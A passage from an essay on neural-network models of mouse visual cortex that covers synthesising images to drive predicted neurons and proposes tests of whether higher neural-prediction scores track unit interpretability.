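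Researchers can also use a twin to create an image that should drive a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. They start with a random image, calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the predicted response, adjust the pixels to increase that response, and repeat. They limit the overall contrast so that the response can't rise simply because the image became stronger. Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, the predicted response is 3a + 4b, and the contrast limit is a² + b² = 1. Using only the first pixel gives a response of 3, while the best image, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, gives 5.

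The experimenters then show the image to the same animal and compare the neuron's response with its responses to other images. A 2019 study led by Edgar Walker did this in mouse visual cortex and confirmed that the synthesised images drove the neurons. Turishcheva and colleagues list it with later studies that also tested model predictions in animals. The method is now part of routine data collection, and the OmniMouse recordings include responses to model-generated images like Walker's.

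This is the best case for the practical value of accurate prediction. It gives researchers a picture of what a neuron prefers, which the experiment can prove wrong. However, Prince and colleagues found in their monkey experiments that a high score on photographs doesn't guarantee success.

A researcher could use the synthesised image to learn what a mouse neuron prefers without understanding any of the model's units. The image depends only on how the predicted response changes with the pixels, so rotating a layer's activations and cancelling the rotation in the next layer would produce the same image.

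### A direct test of interpretability

Testing whether networks with higher neural scores are easier to interpret requires measuring both the score and interpretability in the same networks. Lima and colleagues come close with linear probes, but these measure whether information is available, not whether a person can explain how the network uses it.

Nayebi and colleagues' networks would be a good starting point, because some, such as the contrastive and label-trained versions of AlexNet, share an architecture and differ only in training. People or AI agents who don't know a network's neural score could describe a sample of its units and directions. Researchers could then test the descriptions much as Tigges and colleagues did, by using them to predict which new images will activate a unit and to create images that activate it strongly. Switching a unit off would show whether its description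 also predicts the unit's effect on the network's output.

The test should include a rotated copy of each network, which would have the same ridge score as the original. If descriptions of the copy's units were as accurate as descriptions of the original's, the test would not be measuring anything specific to single units. Descriptions of directions should be equally accurate in both networks if the method for finding the directions doesn't favour single units.

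Cammarata's two versions of InceptionV1 offer an even simpler comparison, because the units in their last layers differ so much in how easy they are to interpret. Researchers could score both versions on the mouse recordings, layer by layer. They would have to include the late layers, where the original network's units were hardest to interpret, even if earlier layers predicted mouse neurons better. If the late layers of both versions predicted those neurons equally well, the score would not reflect one of the largest known differences in interpretability between two otherwise similar vision networks.
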